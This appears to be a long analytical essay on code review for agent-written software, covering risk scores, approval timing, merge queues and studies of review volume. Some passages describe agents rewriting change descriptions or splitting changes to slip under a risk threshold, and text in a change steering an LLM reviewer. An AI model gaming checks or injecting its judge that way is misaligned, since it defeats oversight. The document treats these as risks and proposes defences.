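These ratios don't show that automated review is as safe as human review. RADAR selects the changes least likely to do harm, so its changes would look safer even without any automated review. The earlier test of the Diff Risk Score, done under ordinary human review before RADAR, suggests how large this effect is. The safest half of the changes contained 11.5% of the incidents, about one eighth as many as the riskiest half. Stricter thresholds, exclusions and the demand for a clean record would widen the gap further. To measure the effect of replacing the reviewer, Meta would have to send a random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues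 acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random.

The denominator also makes RADAR look safer than it is. Adams and colleagues divide reverts and incidents by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it did not merge, and a change that never merges can't cause an incident. If nobody merged the 203,570 changes that RADAR didn't, and the comparison rate counts only merged changes, RADAR's rate would be a little over half the comparison rate for reverts and about one thirty-first of it for incidents. The true ratios probably lie between these and the published ones, since people presumably merged some of the changes that RADAR turned down.

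Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took 330% longer, a reduction of about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, a reduction of about 70%. They also report a 35% cut in the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review, which is possible. Both figures compare RADAR's easier changes with the harder ones that people review.

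The evidence for loosening the threshold is even weaker. After Meta moved it from the 25th to the 50th percentile, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. But they don't give the approval rate from before the move, so readers can't tell how the move affected it. Their incident ratio also covers all 535,290 changes, so it doesn't show whether the additional ones caused incidents more often.

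### When a review is worth its cost

To decide how many of the ranked changes people should review, a team has to compare the harm a review would prevent with the time and effort the review takes.

Let p be the chance that a change does harm and L the loss if it does. If the team merges the change without approval, it should expect to lose p × L. If it requires approval, the reviewer stops the harm with probability d, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L. But the review has a cost, c, made up of the reviewer's pay and the harm done by the delay. It also uses up time that the reviewer could have spent on something else. Let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the value of that other work beyond what it would have cost. Approval is the better choice when

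c + λ + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides gives the rule: **require approval when p × L × d > c + λ.**

Suppose one in 100 changes to the online shop's refund calculation makes the shop pay out too much, each such mistake costs $40,000 before anyone finds it, and a reviewer catches half of them. Reviewing a change is then worth 0.01 × $40,000 × 0.5, or $200. Half an hour of an engineer's time costs $50 and the delay another $20, so c is $70. If the engineer would otherwise have done work worth $60 more than its cost, the total is $130, which is less than $200, so the shop should require approval.

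A longer queue can reverse the answer. If more valuable reviews are waiting and λ rises to $150, the total becomes $220 and this review is no longer worth doing. If reviewers start to skim and catch only three mistakes in ten, the review is worth $120, less than the original total of $130. In either case, the shop should keep reviewing refund changes and first remove the reviews that prevent the least harm, because that lowers λ for all the others and gives reviewers time to read properly.

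#### Finding the numbers

To estimate p, the chance of harm, a team has to group past changes by score and find the share of each group that caused incidents. A percentile doesn't give this probability directly. The share understates the risk of merging without review, because most of those changes were reviewed and it leaves out the faults that reviewers caught. If reviewers caught half the faults, the rate without review would be twice as high.

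The score also doesn't estimate L. Meta's version predicts whether a change will cause an incident, but not how much the incident would cost. The team has to supply the loss for each area of the code, and this can matter more than the score. With the costs above, a refund change needs approval once its chance of harm exceeds 0.65%. A change to an internal report, where a mistake costs $2,000, needs approval only above 13%. A single threshold for the whole repository would either send reviewers too many report changes or let risky refund changes merge without approval.

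People know least about d. Experts at Meta examined every production incident linked to RADAR, and the paper says none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". If this means that a reviewer would have missed every incident, d may be close to zero for the low-risk changes that RADAR handles, and requiring approval for those changes would waste time. But the paper's wording is ambiguous, and Meta was judging its own system with hindsight.

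A tool might raise d by showing reviewers where to look. Liu and colleagues highlighted the two blocks of each change that had the highest attention in Meta's model. In changes that had caused outages, those blocks covered the lines at fault 53.85% of the time, and reviewers had to read only 26.28% of the changed lines on average. In the remaining cases, a reviewer who trusted the highlighting would have looked in the wrong place.

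Better evidence on delay comes from a randomized trial at Meta, which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. The trial covered 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. Half followed the normal process. The other half got an additional recommended reviewer, and a warning appeared if the author tried to merge without resolving the risk. In that half, the time from publishing to merging was only 0.45% longer, while reviewers wrote 6.18% more comments and authors abandoned 13.09% more changes. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason, so a gate they can't bypass would probably cause more delay.

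The rule leaves out benefits of human review such as spreading knowledge of the code. Adams and colleagues consider losing these benefits acceptable at Meta for now but warn that this may change as RADAR handles more work.

### What a wider threshold buys

Adams and colleagues explain the score with an example in which it flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose ten of 1,000 changes are harmful. The gate sends 100 changes to reviewers, including six of the harmful ones. If reviewers catch half of those, they stop three. The other seven merge, four because the score missed them and three because reviewers did. The team does about 33 reviews for each harmful change it stops. If it had picked the 100 changes at random, it would have needed an average of 200 reviews for each one.

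The 60% is only an illustration. The best model that Abreu and colleagues tested caught 42.3% at this threshold, and Liu and colleagues still cite "over 40%". The next table applies the measured rates to the same 1,000 changes. Its last column shows the number of extra reviews per extra harmful change stopped, compared with the row above.

| Gate | Reviews | Harmful changes sent to review | Stopped, if reviewers catch half | Extra reviews per extra harmful change stopped |
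|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 50 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 38 |
| Riskiest 10% | 100 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 62 |
| Riskiest 50% | 500 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 173 |

Widening the gate from 10% to 50% roughly doubles the number of harmful changes stopped, but it takes five times as many reviews. That is 173 extra reviews for each additional harmful change stopped, or about $22,500 if each review costs $130, including λ. The wider gate is worthwhile if the average harmful change costs more than that. If the average is $10,000, the team should stay much closer to 10%, where stopping the last harmful change costs about $8,100 in reviews.

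If the heavier load cuts reviewers' catch rate from 50% to 40%, as in the earlier example, the wide gate stops 3.5 harmful changes, and each extra one stopped takes about 280 reviews. Harmful changes may also be rarer than one in 100. At Meta's rate of two in a thousand, every figure in the last column would be five times as large.

Kurup and colleagues skipped this calculation and set their cut-off without estimating losses or reviewer time. They argue, sensibly, that missing a risky change is worse than an unnecessary review. But they chose the cut-off that maximised F1, a statistic that gives equal weight to finding risky changes and avoiding false alarms. That cut-off may still happen to suit Prime Video.

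A team also has to choose whether to set the threshold as a percentile or a fixed probability. If it recalculates the percentile on current changes, the share sent to reviewers stays steady, but the risk it accepts may change. For example, a team that exempts the safest half of changes from review would still exempt half if every change became more dangerous. A fixed probability keeps the accepted risk steady as long as the score stays accurate, but the review queue can grow. It is safer to use a fixed probability and treat a sudden rise in flagged changes as a warning.

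### How scores fail

#### Agents change

Abreu and colleagues used training data that ended in May 2023, before agents wrote much of the code, and they warn that the score may get worse without retraining. The regression also uses the number of changes the author has merged, which has become a weaker sign of experience now that agents write so many of them.

It is hard to predict how well a score will work in a new setting. In another part of Meta, the 10% of changes that the trained model ranked riskiest accounted for 39.4% of incidents, almost as large a share as where it was trained. Dao and colleagues saw a larger drop when they applied their effort model to unfamiliar repositories. The chance that it ranked a laborious pull request above an easy one fell from 0.96 to 0.83, where 0.5 would be guesswork. With size as the only input, that chance fell from 0.93 to 0.65. The full model still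 performed well on an agent left out of the training data.

Once a gate works, reviewers fix some dangerous changes before they merge, and the record then lists them as harmless. A risk model retrained on that record learns to score similar changes as safe. The team should therefore keep the first version of each change and mark it as risky if the reviewer found a serious fault. It should also restart a runbook's 60-day record whenever it replaces the AI model behind the runbook, because the old record describes the previous model's work.

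#### Some harms are too rare to learn

Even with 855,282 changes, Meta had fewer than 2,000 incidents to learn from, and most companies would have far fewer. A type of harm that has happened only twice will barely affect the score. Harm that nobody noticed will make the score less accurate, because the changes that caused it are counted as safe. The missing permission check in the shop's discount fix could easily be one of these rare or unnoticed problems.

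The score doesn't cover every source of harm. Meta reports that configuration changes are another large source of incidents, and it is building separate models for them. A low score should therefore never cancel a path rule. If changes to the payments folder require a named reviewer, they should get one even when the score is close to zero.

#### Authors learn to score low

Meta's review screen tells authors why a change scored high and what they can do about it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the test plan was two characters long, and the advice was to write a fuller one, make smaller changes and get two approvals. Following this advice may well make the change safer, but authors may also just make it look safer by padding the test plan or splitting one dangerous piece of work into five changes that each pass. An agent that can see its score could do this in minutes, rewriting the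 description until the change scores below the threshold without changing the dangerous line.

The trial by Paraspatki and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether a lower risk score means a safer change. With the extra reviewer and the warning, 9.56% more changes finished below the high-risk threshold. Some authors had reworked their code to get below it, and the additional comments suggest that some of the improvement was real. But, as Paraspatki and colleagues point out, the score is a model's output, and they did not measure whether incidents fell.

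One remedy is to block the merge if any version of the change scored high, until someone other than the author agrees that the risk is gone. This weakens the incentive to improve a change, so the team should let the reviewer clear genuine improvements quickly. It should also check whether changes that dropped below the threshold after editing cause more incidents than changes that started below it.

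#### The change can influence its own judge

A language model that assesses a change reads text the author wrote, including the title, comments and code. Some of that text may steer the model towards a favourable answer, whether an attacker put it there or an agent copied it from a web page. Requiring high confidence offers little protection, because text that changes the verdict can also raise the model's confidence. The older regression never reads the text, so it doesn't have this weakness, but authors can still lower a change's score by splitting it.

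The best defence is to keep the most important decisions away from the model. An ordinary program should apply the path rules and exclusions before any model reads the change, and the model should not be able to override them. RADAR applies its exclusions this way to bot-written changes and accepts bots only from sources that Meta has vetted. An organisation that takes pull requests from strangers should be more cautious and let the model send changes to a person but never approve them on its own.

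## Choosing whether a person approves before coding, at merge or before release

Once a rule or risk score identifies the changes that need a person's approval, the team has to choose when that person decides. Approval usually happens at merge, but a person can also approve the agent's plan before it writes any code, or the finished version just before customers get it. Deciding earlier avoids wasted work, but the person has less evidence to go on.

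### Five points for a human decision

| When the person decides | What the reviewer can see | What harm can occur first | Who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before coding | The goal and the design, but no code | Almost none | The agent and whoever asked for the work |
| At the merge | The exact edit and its test results | Only what the agent can do with its own access while it works | The author, and anyone whose work builds on the change |
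| During a waiting period after automated approval | The same, plus the automated verdict | None until the period ends, but then the change merges even if nobody has looked | Every change, for a fixed time |
| After the merge | The edit and how it has behaved so far | Anything the code can do once it is live | Nobody |
| At release | The assembled version running on test servers | Harm to colleagues and internal systems that already use the shared code | Customers, and every other change in the same release |

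Suppose an agent at the online shop prepares two changes. One is a database migration, a script that permanently deletes a column of old delivery notes from the live database. The other is a new checkout page behind a feature flag, a setting that keeps the page inactive until someone turns it on.

#### The migration

Before the agent writes the script, a reviewer can ask whether any program still reads the column, and suggest that the shop stop using it for a month before deleting it. Changing the plan takes almost no work at this stage. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to reorganising software development around agents, combines requirements and design in one working session with an agent, so such questions needn't take weeks. But even if the plan is sound, the script may still delete the wrong column.

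At the merge, the reviewer can check the script itself but can't see how it will behave on the live data. Testing it on a database with 500 orders won't show that the deletion blocks new orders for ten minutes on the live database, which has 50 million.

A waiting period like the one Meta's RADAR applies to bot changes is a bad fit for the migration, because the change goes ahead unless someone objects. If the one person who knows what the column is for is away during that period, the script runs anyway. Review after the merge is worse, because if merging triggers the script, the data is already lost by the time anyone reviews the change.

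Reviewers have the best evidence about a migration script just before it runs on live data. By then the team can rehearse it on a recent copy, count the rows it changes and check that a backup can be restored. A named reviewer should see those results before approving the run. In some companies merging starts the migration automatically, so the team should either rehearse and approve it before the merge or separate the two steps. Releasing the migration on its own also means that other changes don't have to wait for its approval.

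#### The checkout page

When a new page is behind a feature flag, a quick look at a sketch before coding may stop the agent from building something nobody wants. Holding up the merge achieves much less, because customers can't see the page while the flag is off and a reviewer can't tell from the code whether people will find the "pay" button. A waiting period is harmless here, and so is a review after the merge if it finishes before anyone turns on the flag.

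The main danger at merge is an edit the flag doesn't cover, such as a change to a style file that every page shares. An automated test can compare the site with the flag off before and after the change, and send the change to a person if anything differs.

The page is released when someone turns on its flag. The reviewer can then try the page, show it to staff and offer it to 1% of customers. Many teams keep their flag settings in a separate system that branch protection doesn't cover, so that system needs its own approval rule. Without one, a team could require approval for every merge and still let anyone, including an agent, release the page with one click.

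Anthropic used flags heavily in August 2026, during a two-week effort to speed up claude.ai. According to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026), people approved all of the more than 3,000 changes. The team put risky changes behind flags, released the riskiest to employees first, and says that none of the changes caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. At Meta's rate of about two incidents per thousand changes, 3,000 changes would cause about six. However, the two companies may define incidents differently, and the team used approval and gradual release together, so we can't tell which of them prevented harm. Flags also create work. The engineers added nearly 200 over the two weeks and had removed more than half by the end.

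### Testing after the merge at Anthropic

Automated approval doesn't end the waiting, because changes also queue for tests. A merge queue lines up approved changes, combines each with the latest shared code, tests the combination and merges it if the tests pass. This catches changes that work alone but fail together, for example when one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name. Buildkite's *What AI is teaching us about CI* describes a customer whose maintenance agent submitted so many routine updates that urgent work got stuck behind them and a release slipped. (CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic building and testing of changes. Buildkite sells tools for it.)

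An ordinary merge queue, which locks the whole repository for each merge, can't work at the rate Anthropic now merges changes. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an average of about 2,500 merges a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. The September rate is about 21 a minute, so more than 600 other changes would merge during a half-hour test run. *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*, which translates part of the post into French, reports that hundreds or even thousands of changes can merge while tests run.

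@IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* reports that Anthropic concentrates on automated tests that run after the merge and before deployment. Claude quickly fixes the resulting conflicts. Anthropic also replaced Git, the standard program for storing and combining versions of code, with its own system, Scion. Seven people built Scion and a new code review tool, and moved the company's main repository to Scion in five months.

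Those engineers still review every proposed change to Scion, but they now examine what each change is meant to do instead of reading every line, according to a passage from the post that Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* quotes. This practice covers one team and one system, so it doesn't show that a person reviews all 30,000 daily merges, which would take 500 hours a day even at one minute each.

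Reviewing the intent can stop an agent from solving the wrong problem. The Scion engineers often had to tell Claude "no" because it broke basic constraints of the system or added complexity to handle hypothetical problems. But an intent review would probably have missed the flaw in the shop's discount fix, which had the right purpose but lacked a permission check. A team that reviews only intent depends on tests and automated review to find such faults.

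#### What the design needs in order to be safe

Testing after the merge is safe only if a merge can't do serious harm by itself. The release system must block any version that hasn't passed the later tests, and no migration may run on merge. Even then, build servers and developers' machines may run the new code immediately, so a malicious package could steal passwords before the tests finish. Anthropic, describing how it secures its own development, lists poisoned dependencies and agents influenced by an attacker among the threats it designs against, and says it uses strict access limits to contain the damage. A team that tests after the merge should still require a person to approve changes to dependency files, build scripts and the tests themselves before they are merged.

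The team must also be able to find the faulty change quickly. If a test fails after 600 merges, engineers can test the version halfway through, discard the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat. This takes about ten runs, or five hours if each run takes half an hour. Another 6,000 or so changes merge in that time, and some may depend on the faulty one. The search therefore needs much faster tests or enough machines to test many versions at once.

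Release needs its own controls. In an example from an Anthropic course, the job that releases to staging (a private copy of the live system) has a credential that works only there. A production release requires a ticket, and a single command restores the previous version. The example also includes measuring server errors for five minutes after a release, which would reveal a crash but not a missing permission check.

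Alarms can miss a bad release if they are switched off during deployments. Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives a sample rule that alerts the engineer on duty if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes, except during a known deployment. At a company that deploys all day, this alarm would be off for most of the day, including the minutes when a bad release is most likely to set it off.

More merges cause more incidents even if the quality of each change holds steady. At Meta's incident rate, 30,000 merges a day would cause about 60 incidents a day. Anthropic's merges may be smaller or safer than Meta's, but if merges increase twelvefold, the incident rate must fall to a twelfth to keep the number of incidents constant. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that incidents grew roughly in proportion as merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about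 30 to 74.

Anthropic's figures for the team behind Claude Code are more favourable. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that the team was merging over twice as many changes in September as in June, and that the share it had to revert was over 40% lower. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The figures come from the launch of a product that reviews and approves changes, and reverts are only a rough sign of faults.

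### Approval boards and peer review

Many companies add an approval between the merge and the release. A change advisory board, usually managers and specialists from outside the team, reviews a description of the change and decides whether to release it. The best-known evidence against these boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now part of Google that surveys people who build and run software.

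In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim used DORA's surveys to compare four arrangements: outside approval of every change, approval of high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process. Teams with peer review or no process delivered software better than teams with outside approval. Approving only high-risk changes did not correlate with performance. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their main result, that outside approval correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed.

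DORA's 2019 report, with about 1,000 respondents, similarly found that organisations requiring formal approval from an outside body, such as a board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that this approval reduced failures.

Part of the 2.6 figure follows from how DORA defines performance. It ranks organisations partly by how quickly and how often they release, and a board that meets once a week makes releases slower and less frequent. The finding on failures matters more, but the survey measured failures only roughly. Respondents volunteered to take part and estimated their own failure rate by choosing a broad band. The lowest band ran from 0 to 15%, so the survey would have missed a board's effect if it cut failures from 10% to 5%. Organisations with fragile systems may also be more likely to set up a board, which would hide any good it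 does.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, examined about a million production changes, according to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). It found that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none in 2019, and it questioned whether the boards were effective. A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence that a board is ineffective, since a team that expects questions may fix or withdraw a bad change before the meeting. Projects in Siddiq and colleagues' data merged 83.5% of people's ordinary pull requests, and that rate doesn't show that peer review is useless either.

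The case against boards doesn't apply to a named reviewer who reads the code. A board can notice that two teams plan to change the same network on the same night, but it can't find a rounding error from a one-page description, as a colleague reading the code can. A security specialist from another team also counts as a peer reviewer if she reads the change and knows the system.

Some contracts and regulators require approval from outside the team. Octopus Deploy, which sells release software, found that teams performed better when the request went through their own manager than when it went straight to another department. It attributes this to other departments responding faster to managers, so the finding is about delay, not about whether approvers catch faults.

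DORA's 2025 report, which is mainly about AI, found that 90% of respondents used AI at work and that greater use was associated with faster but less stable delivery. These findings weaken any argument based only on the older surveys, whose respondents were judging code that people wrote, but they don't show when a person should approve changes.

### The case for replacing human inspection

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over most review from people. Review is meant to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes, and he argues that agents can now serve each of these purposes more cheaply. An agent can also consult the whole file, its history and the tests, while a person usually reads only the edit.

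His second claim is that letting agents write the code while people must review it all is a dead end. Agents' code looks plausible even when it is wrong, so tired reviewers approve it once the tests pass. The review queue also grows as fast as the agents speed up. Finally, he argues that review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their hours on it, and the faults only a person would catch become rarer as agents improve.

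Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. He would also have a person step in when a reviewing agent is unsure or when a change depends on requirements that no agent has access to. A team that gates only its riskiest 10% of changes already works much as he recommends. The main disagreement is over ordinary features and bug fixes, which he would merge on an agent's approval alone.

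The evidence for the first claim is thin. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair known bugs and existing tests are used to check the fixes. It doesn't measure whether agents can find bugs that nobody has described. Anthropic estimates that automated review would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents.

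The second claim also weakens the case for his exceptions, because if people can't find subtle faults in agents' code, their approval provides little assurance for high-risk changes either. The exceptions make more sense if the person contributes something other than close reading, such as knowing that an important customer still uses the column the change would delete. High-risk changes should therefore get both an agent's line-by-line review and a person's judgement.

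#### Shared blind spots

Monperrus accepts that a model may miss the same mistakes it tends to make. This risk applies to Claude Ship, which lets Claude review, repair and approve changes that Claude wrote, within a policy the team sets.

Suppose a month's changes contain 100 faults and a reviewing agent misses 40. If a second agent also misses 40%, but for unrelated reasons, 16 faults get past both. Now suppose that neither agent can recognise 30 of those 40 faults. The second agent can help only with the other ten, and about 31 faults get past both. A person who misses half of all faults, for reasons unrelated to the agent's, would let only 20 through. She would be the better second reviewer even though she misses more faults than either agent when working alone.

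Monperrus proposes using several agents built on different models, requiring them to agree, and giving security changes to specialised models. This should help, but models trained on much the same public code may miss many of the same flaws. He also concedes that nobody has a complete defence against instructions hidden in the code under review, and every agent would read those instructions.

#### Accountability

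Monperrus concedes that legal and organisational rules assume a named human decision-maker, and that automated approval leaves a gap in accountability when a change does harm. He argues that ethical questions should be handled in the requirements and in monitoring after release, with a person called in when an agent flags a change.

For routine changes, this is workable if a named person is accountable for the approval policy and has the authority to tighten it. It works less well when the risk appears only in the code. For example, a plan to "measure how customers use the checkout" may raise no concerns when people discuss the requirements, but the agent may then write code that records full card numbers. If the reviewing agent doesn't flag that change, no person will review it. This is another reason to choose changes for human review by path rules rather than by the agent's own uncertainty.

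#### Lost understanding of the code

Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations and update the documentation at each merge. He accepts that teams may lose the informal conversations that help people learn a system, and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, Honeycomb co-founder Majors (2026) says many engineers see a team's shared understanding of the software as its real product, but reliability engineers like her have never quite believed this. She considers the software's behavior in production the better test, because people forget, miss small details and picture the system differently from how users experience it. She says she isn't telling teams to drop code review now.

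Production data can show that payments are failing, but someone must still decide whether a proposed repair is safe. The Scion engineers could tell Claude "no" because they knew which constraints the system had to satisfy. People can learn this by agreeing on designs and handling outages, without reading every line of code, but not from documents they don't read. Before a team stops reviewing part of its code, two of its engineers should be able to explain, without an agent's help, how that part fails and how to restore it.

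## What rising review volume does to reviewers

An approval protects the code only if the reviewer has time to read the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of how rising review volume affects that time, based on a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months, and the company put no limit on their use of commercial AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

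### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of when each developer used AI tools. To estimate how much AI raised output, they measured how each developer's monthly pull requests changed after first using an AI tool, and compared that with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences because people start at different times, removes lasting differences between developers, but it can't rule out that some people changed their working habits in the same month they took up AI. The estimated average increase ranges from 14% to 42%, depending on the method, and the lowest estimates could be due to chance. The increase grew the longer a developer used the tools.

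He and colleagues describe how review changed over time, but their findings on review don't come from this comparison, because the review figures are a single series for the whole company with nothing to compare it to. They call a review substantive if it includes a comment written by a person, and they call an approval without such a comment a silent approval.

| Measure | Before the surge | End of the study |
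|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People who review (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with only a silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares don't show how the amount of work changed. For every 100 pull requests before the surge, there were 310 by the end. The number people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, the number they silently approved from 50 to about 155, and the number no person reviewed from 11 to 99. There were one and a half times as many reviewers, so on average each wrote about as many commented reviews as before and gave twice as many silent approvals. The median reviewer also wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals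 roughly doubled.

Pull requests also got longer. The averages from He and colleagues for pull requests and changed lines per developer imply that each reviewer faced about 2.4 times as many changed lines as before.

These figures don't prove that reviewers grew tired or careless. Part of the fall in human review came from company policy, because late in the study the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers may also have read some changes carefully and approved them without comment. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, couldn't identify those cases, so they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. Still, someone who reads twice as many changes with the same care should comment on more of them. The number of commented reviews could stay flat if the code improved or if AI reviewers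 had already raised the obvious points, and bots wrote about half of all comments at this company.

Waiting times suggest that careful review had reached a limit. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell. He et al. attribute this fall to the growing share of changes that skipped substantive review, since careful review never returned to its earlier speed.

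### Why flat revert rates don't show that quality held

The company's revert rate stayed flat or fell slightly over the same period. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. There are good reasons not to go further and conclude, as a manager might, that the lost human review had been catching nothing important.

A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the whole change. Developers often write a fix instead. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

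He and colleagues checked whether authors had to repair their own AI-written work. Within seven days of merging a change labelled as AI-written, authors opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests they were simply busier. (The researchers put the difference at 0.3 points, although these two figures are 0.5 apart.) The check covers only fixes by the same author within two weeks, so it would miss a fault that a colleague repaired or that took a month to surface.

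Fast growth also lowers the measured revert rate. He and colleagues divide each month's reverts by the same month's pull requests, but a revert undoes an earlier change. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in January and reverts ten of them in April, while merges grow by 9% a month, roughly the rate at this company. April then has about 1,300 merges, so the ten reverts give a rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 1%. The effect is tiny for faults that surface within a day and largest for those that take a long time to surface, such as the missing permission check in the shop's discount fix.

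In the study, pull requests labelled as AI-written were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which undo an earlier change, perhaps because a developer needs no AI tool to do that. The figure does not measure how often the company had to undo AI-written code.

The rate may therefore have stayed flat because human review caught few faults in these changes, because the AI reviewers caught the same ones, or because faults are building up that nobody has found. Most of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended.

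### Review in 224 organisations with AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares 224 organisations' public code from the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with their code from October 2025 to June 2026. Most of the organisations are AI developers. The paper counts a change as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation, and as AI-written if it carries a visible trace, such as a co-author line from an AI tool. The "non-AI" group therefore contains some AI-written code.

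People reviewed about 80% of non-AI changes, much the same as in 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was usually lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. In June 2026, the rates were 78.8% for non-AI changes and 71.2% for AI-written ones. But the gap nearly disappears when each repository's rate is weighted by its number of core contributors, which makes the June rates 78.2% and 78.1%.

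A made-up example shows how both results can be right. One project has ten core contributors and merges 100 AI-written changes, of which 80 are reviewed. Another has one contributor, who merges 300, of which 180 are reviewed. The review rate across all 400 changes is 65%, but the average weighted by contributors is 78%, because ten of the eleven people work on the project that reviews more. The weighted figure describes what a typical contributor sees. An organisation that wants to know how much of its merged code nobody has reviewed needs the unweighted rate, in which a few very productive people can outweigh everyone else.

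Bodkin and colleagues separately examined 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which they called "fleet operators". People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but 19.8% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes grew from 4.7% to 15.2%.

Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume alone and draw no conclusion about their use of AI, so this is not necessarily the review rate for people who run many agents. The threshold is also not extreme, since the average developer at the company He and colleagues studied was opening about 133 pull requests a quarter by the end. High-volume accounts have had little review all along, and they now produce more of the code. Most of the fall in their review rate comes from repositories that joined the sample later. In the 332 repositories active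 throughout, people reviewed 43.6% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, compared with 44% to 55% in the first three months of 2024.

The study's other main finding is that human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 for non-AI changes and 1.44 for AI-written ones in June 2026. Most of the fall comes from longer changes, though Bodkin and colleagues think it suggests reduced attention. Their monthly figures imply that reviewers wrote about 1.45 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and 1.10 per non-AI change in June 2026, a drop of about a quarter, while the average length of those changes rose from about 370 lines to about 600. AI-written changes drew almost the same number of comments in June, 1.11 each. Reviewers who write fewer comments on much longer changes may well be reading less closely, but the line count includes generated files,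 which they have good reason to skip.

Salesforce, a business software company, has reported a more direct sign that people stop reading long changes. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, says that the company's code volume grew by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews took longer every quarter, but the time spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or even fell. Appajodu and Boyapati conclude that reviewers were no longer engaging meaningfully with these changes. That is plausible, because each line gets less time when a change grows and its review time doesn't. But they give no figures for review time, don't explain how they measured it, and present Salesforce's own review tool as the remedy.

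### AI-written changes sometimes get more attention

Several studies found that AI-written changes get more discussion than others, even as overall review rates fall. He et al. compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the company set its target, changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They were also just as likely as other changes to receive a human review. The overall decline in review is therefore probably due more to volume and company policy than to the label.

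*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code, but a study by He and colleagues found no difference. The number of rounds alone doesn't show whether reviewers were more careful, the code had more faults, or the agent kept misunderstanding the feedback.

In public projects, it matters a great deal who submits the change. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, added human-written pull requests from the same projects to AIDev, the GitHub dataset that Chung and Hassan used. Their results, for merged changes, were:

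| Who wrote and submitted the change | Average comments | Average reviews | No human feedback from anyone but the submitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent, from its own account | 3.25 | 3.2 | 1.7% |
| A person, working with an agent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 79.0% |
| A person, with no agent identified | 2.8 | 5.3 | 19.8% |

Pull requests written by agents drew more comments but fewer reviews than those written by people. Some of those comments may be instructions to the agent, since people often comment to ask for another attempt. The 79% probably reflects how people use OpenAI's Codex, which supplies most of the agent changes in AIDev. Gao and colleagues suggest that many of these changes were for easy tasks, but they didn't test this.

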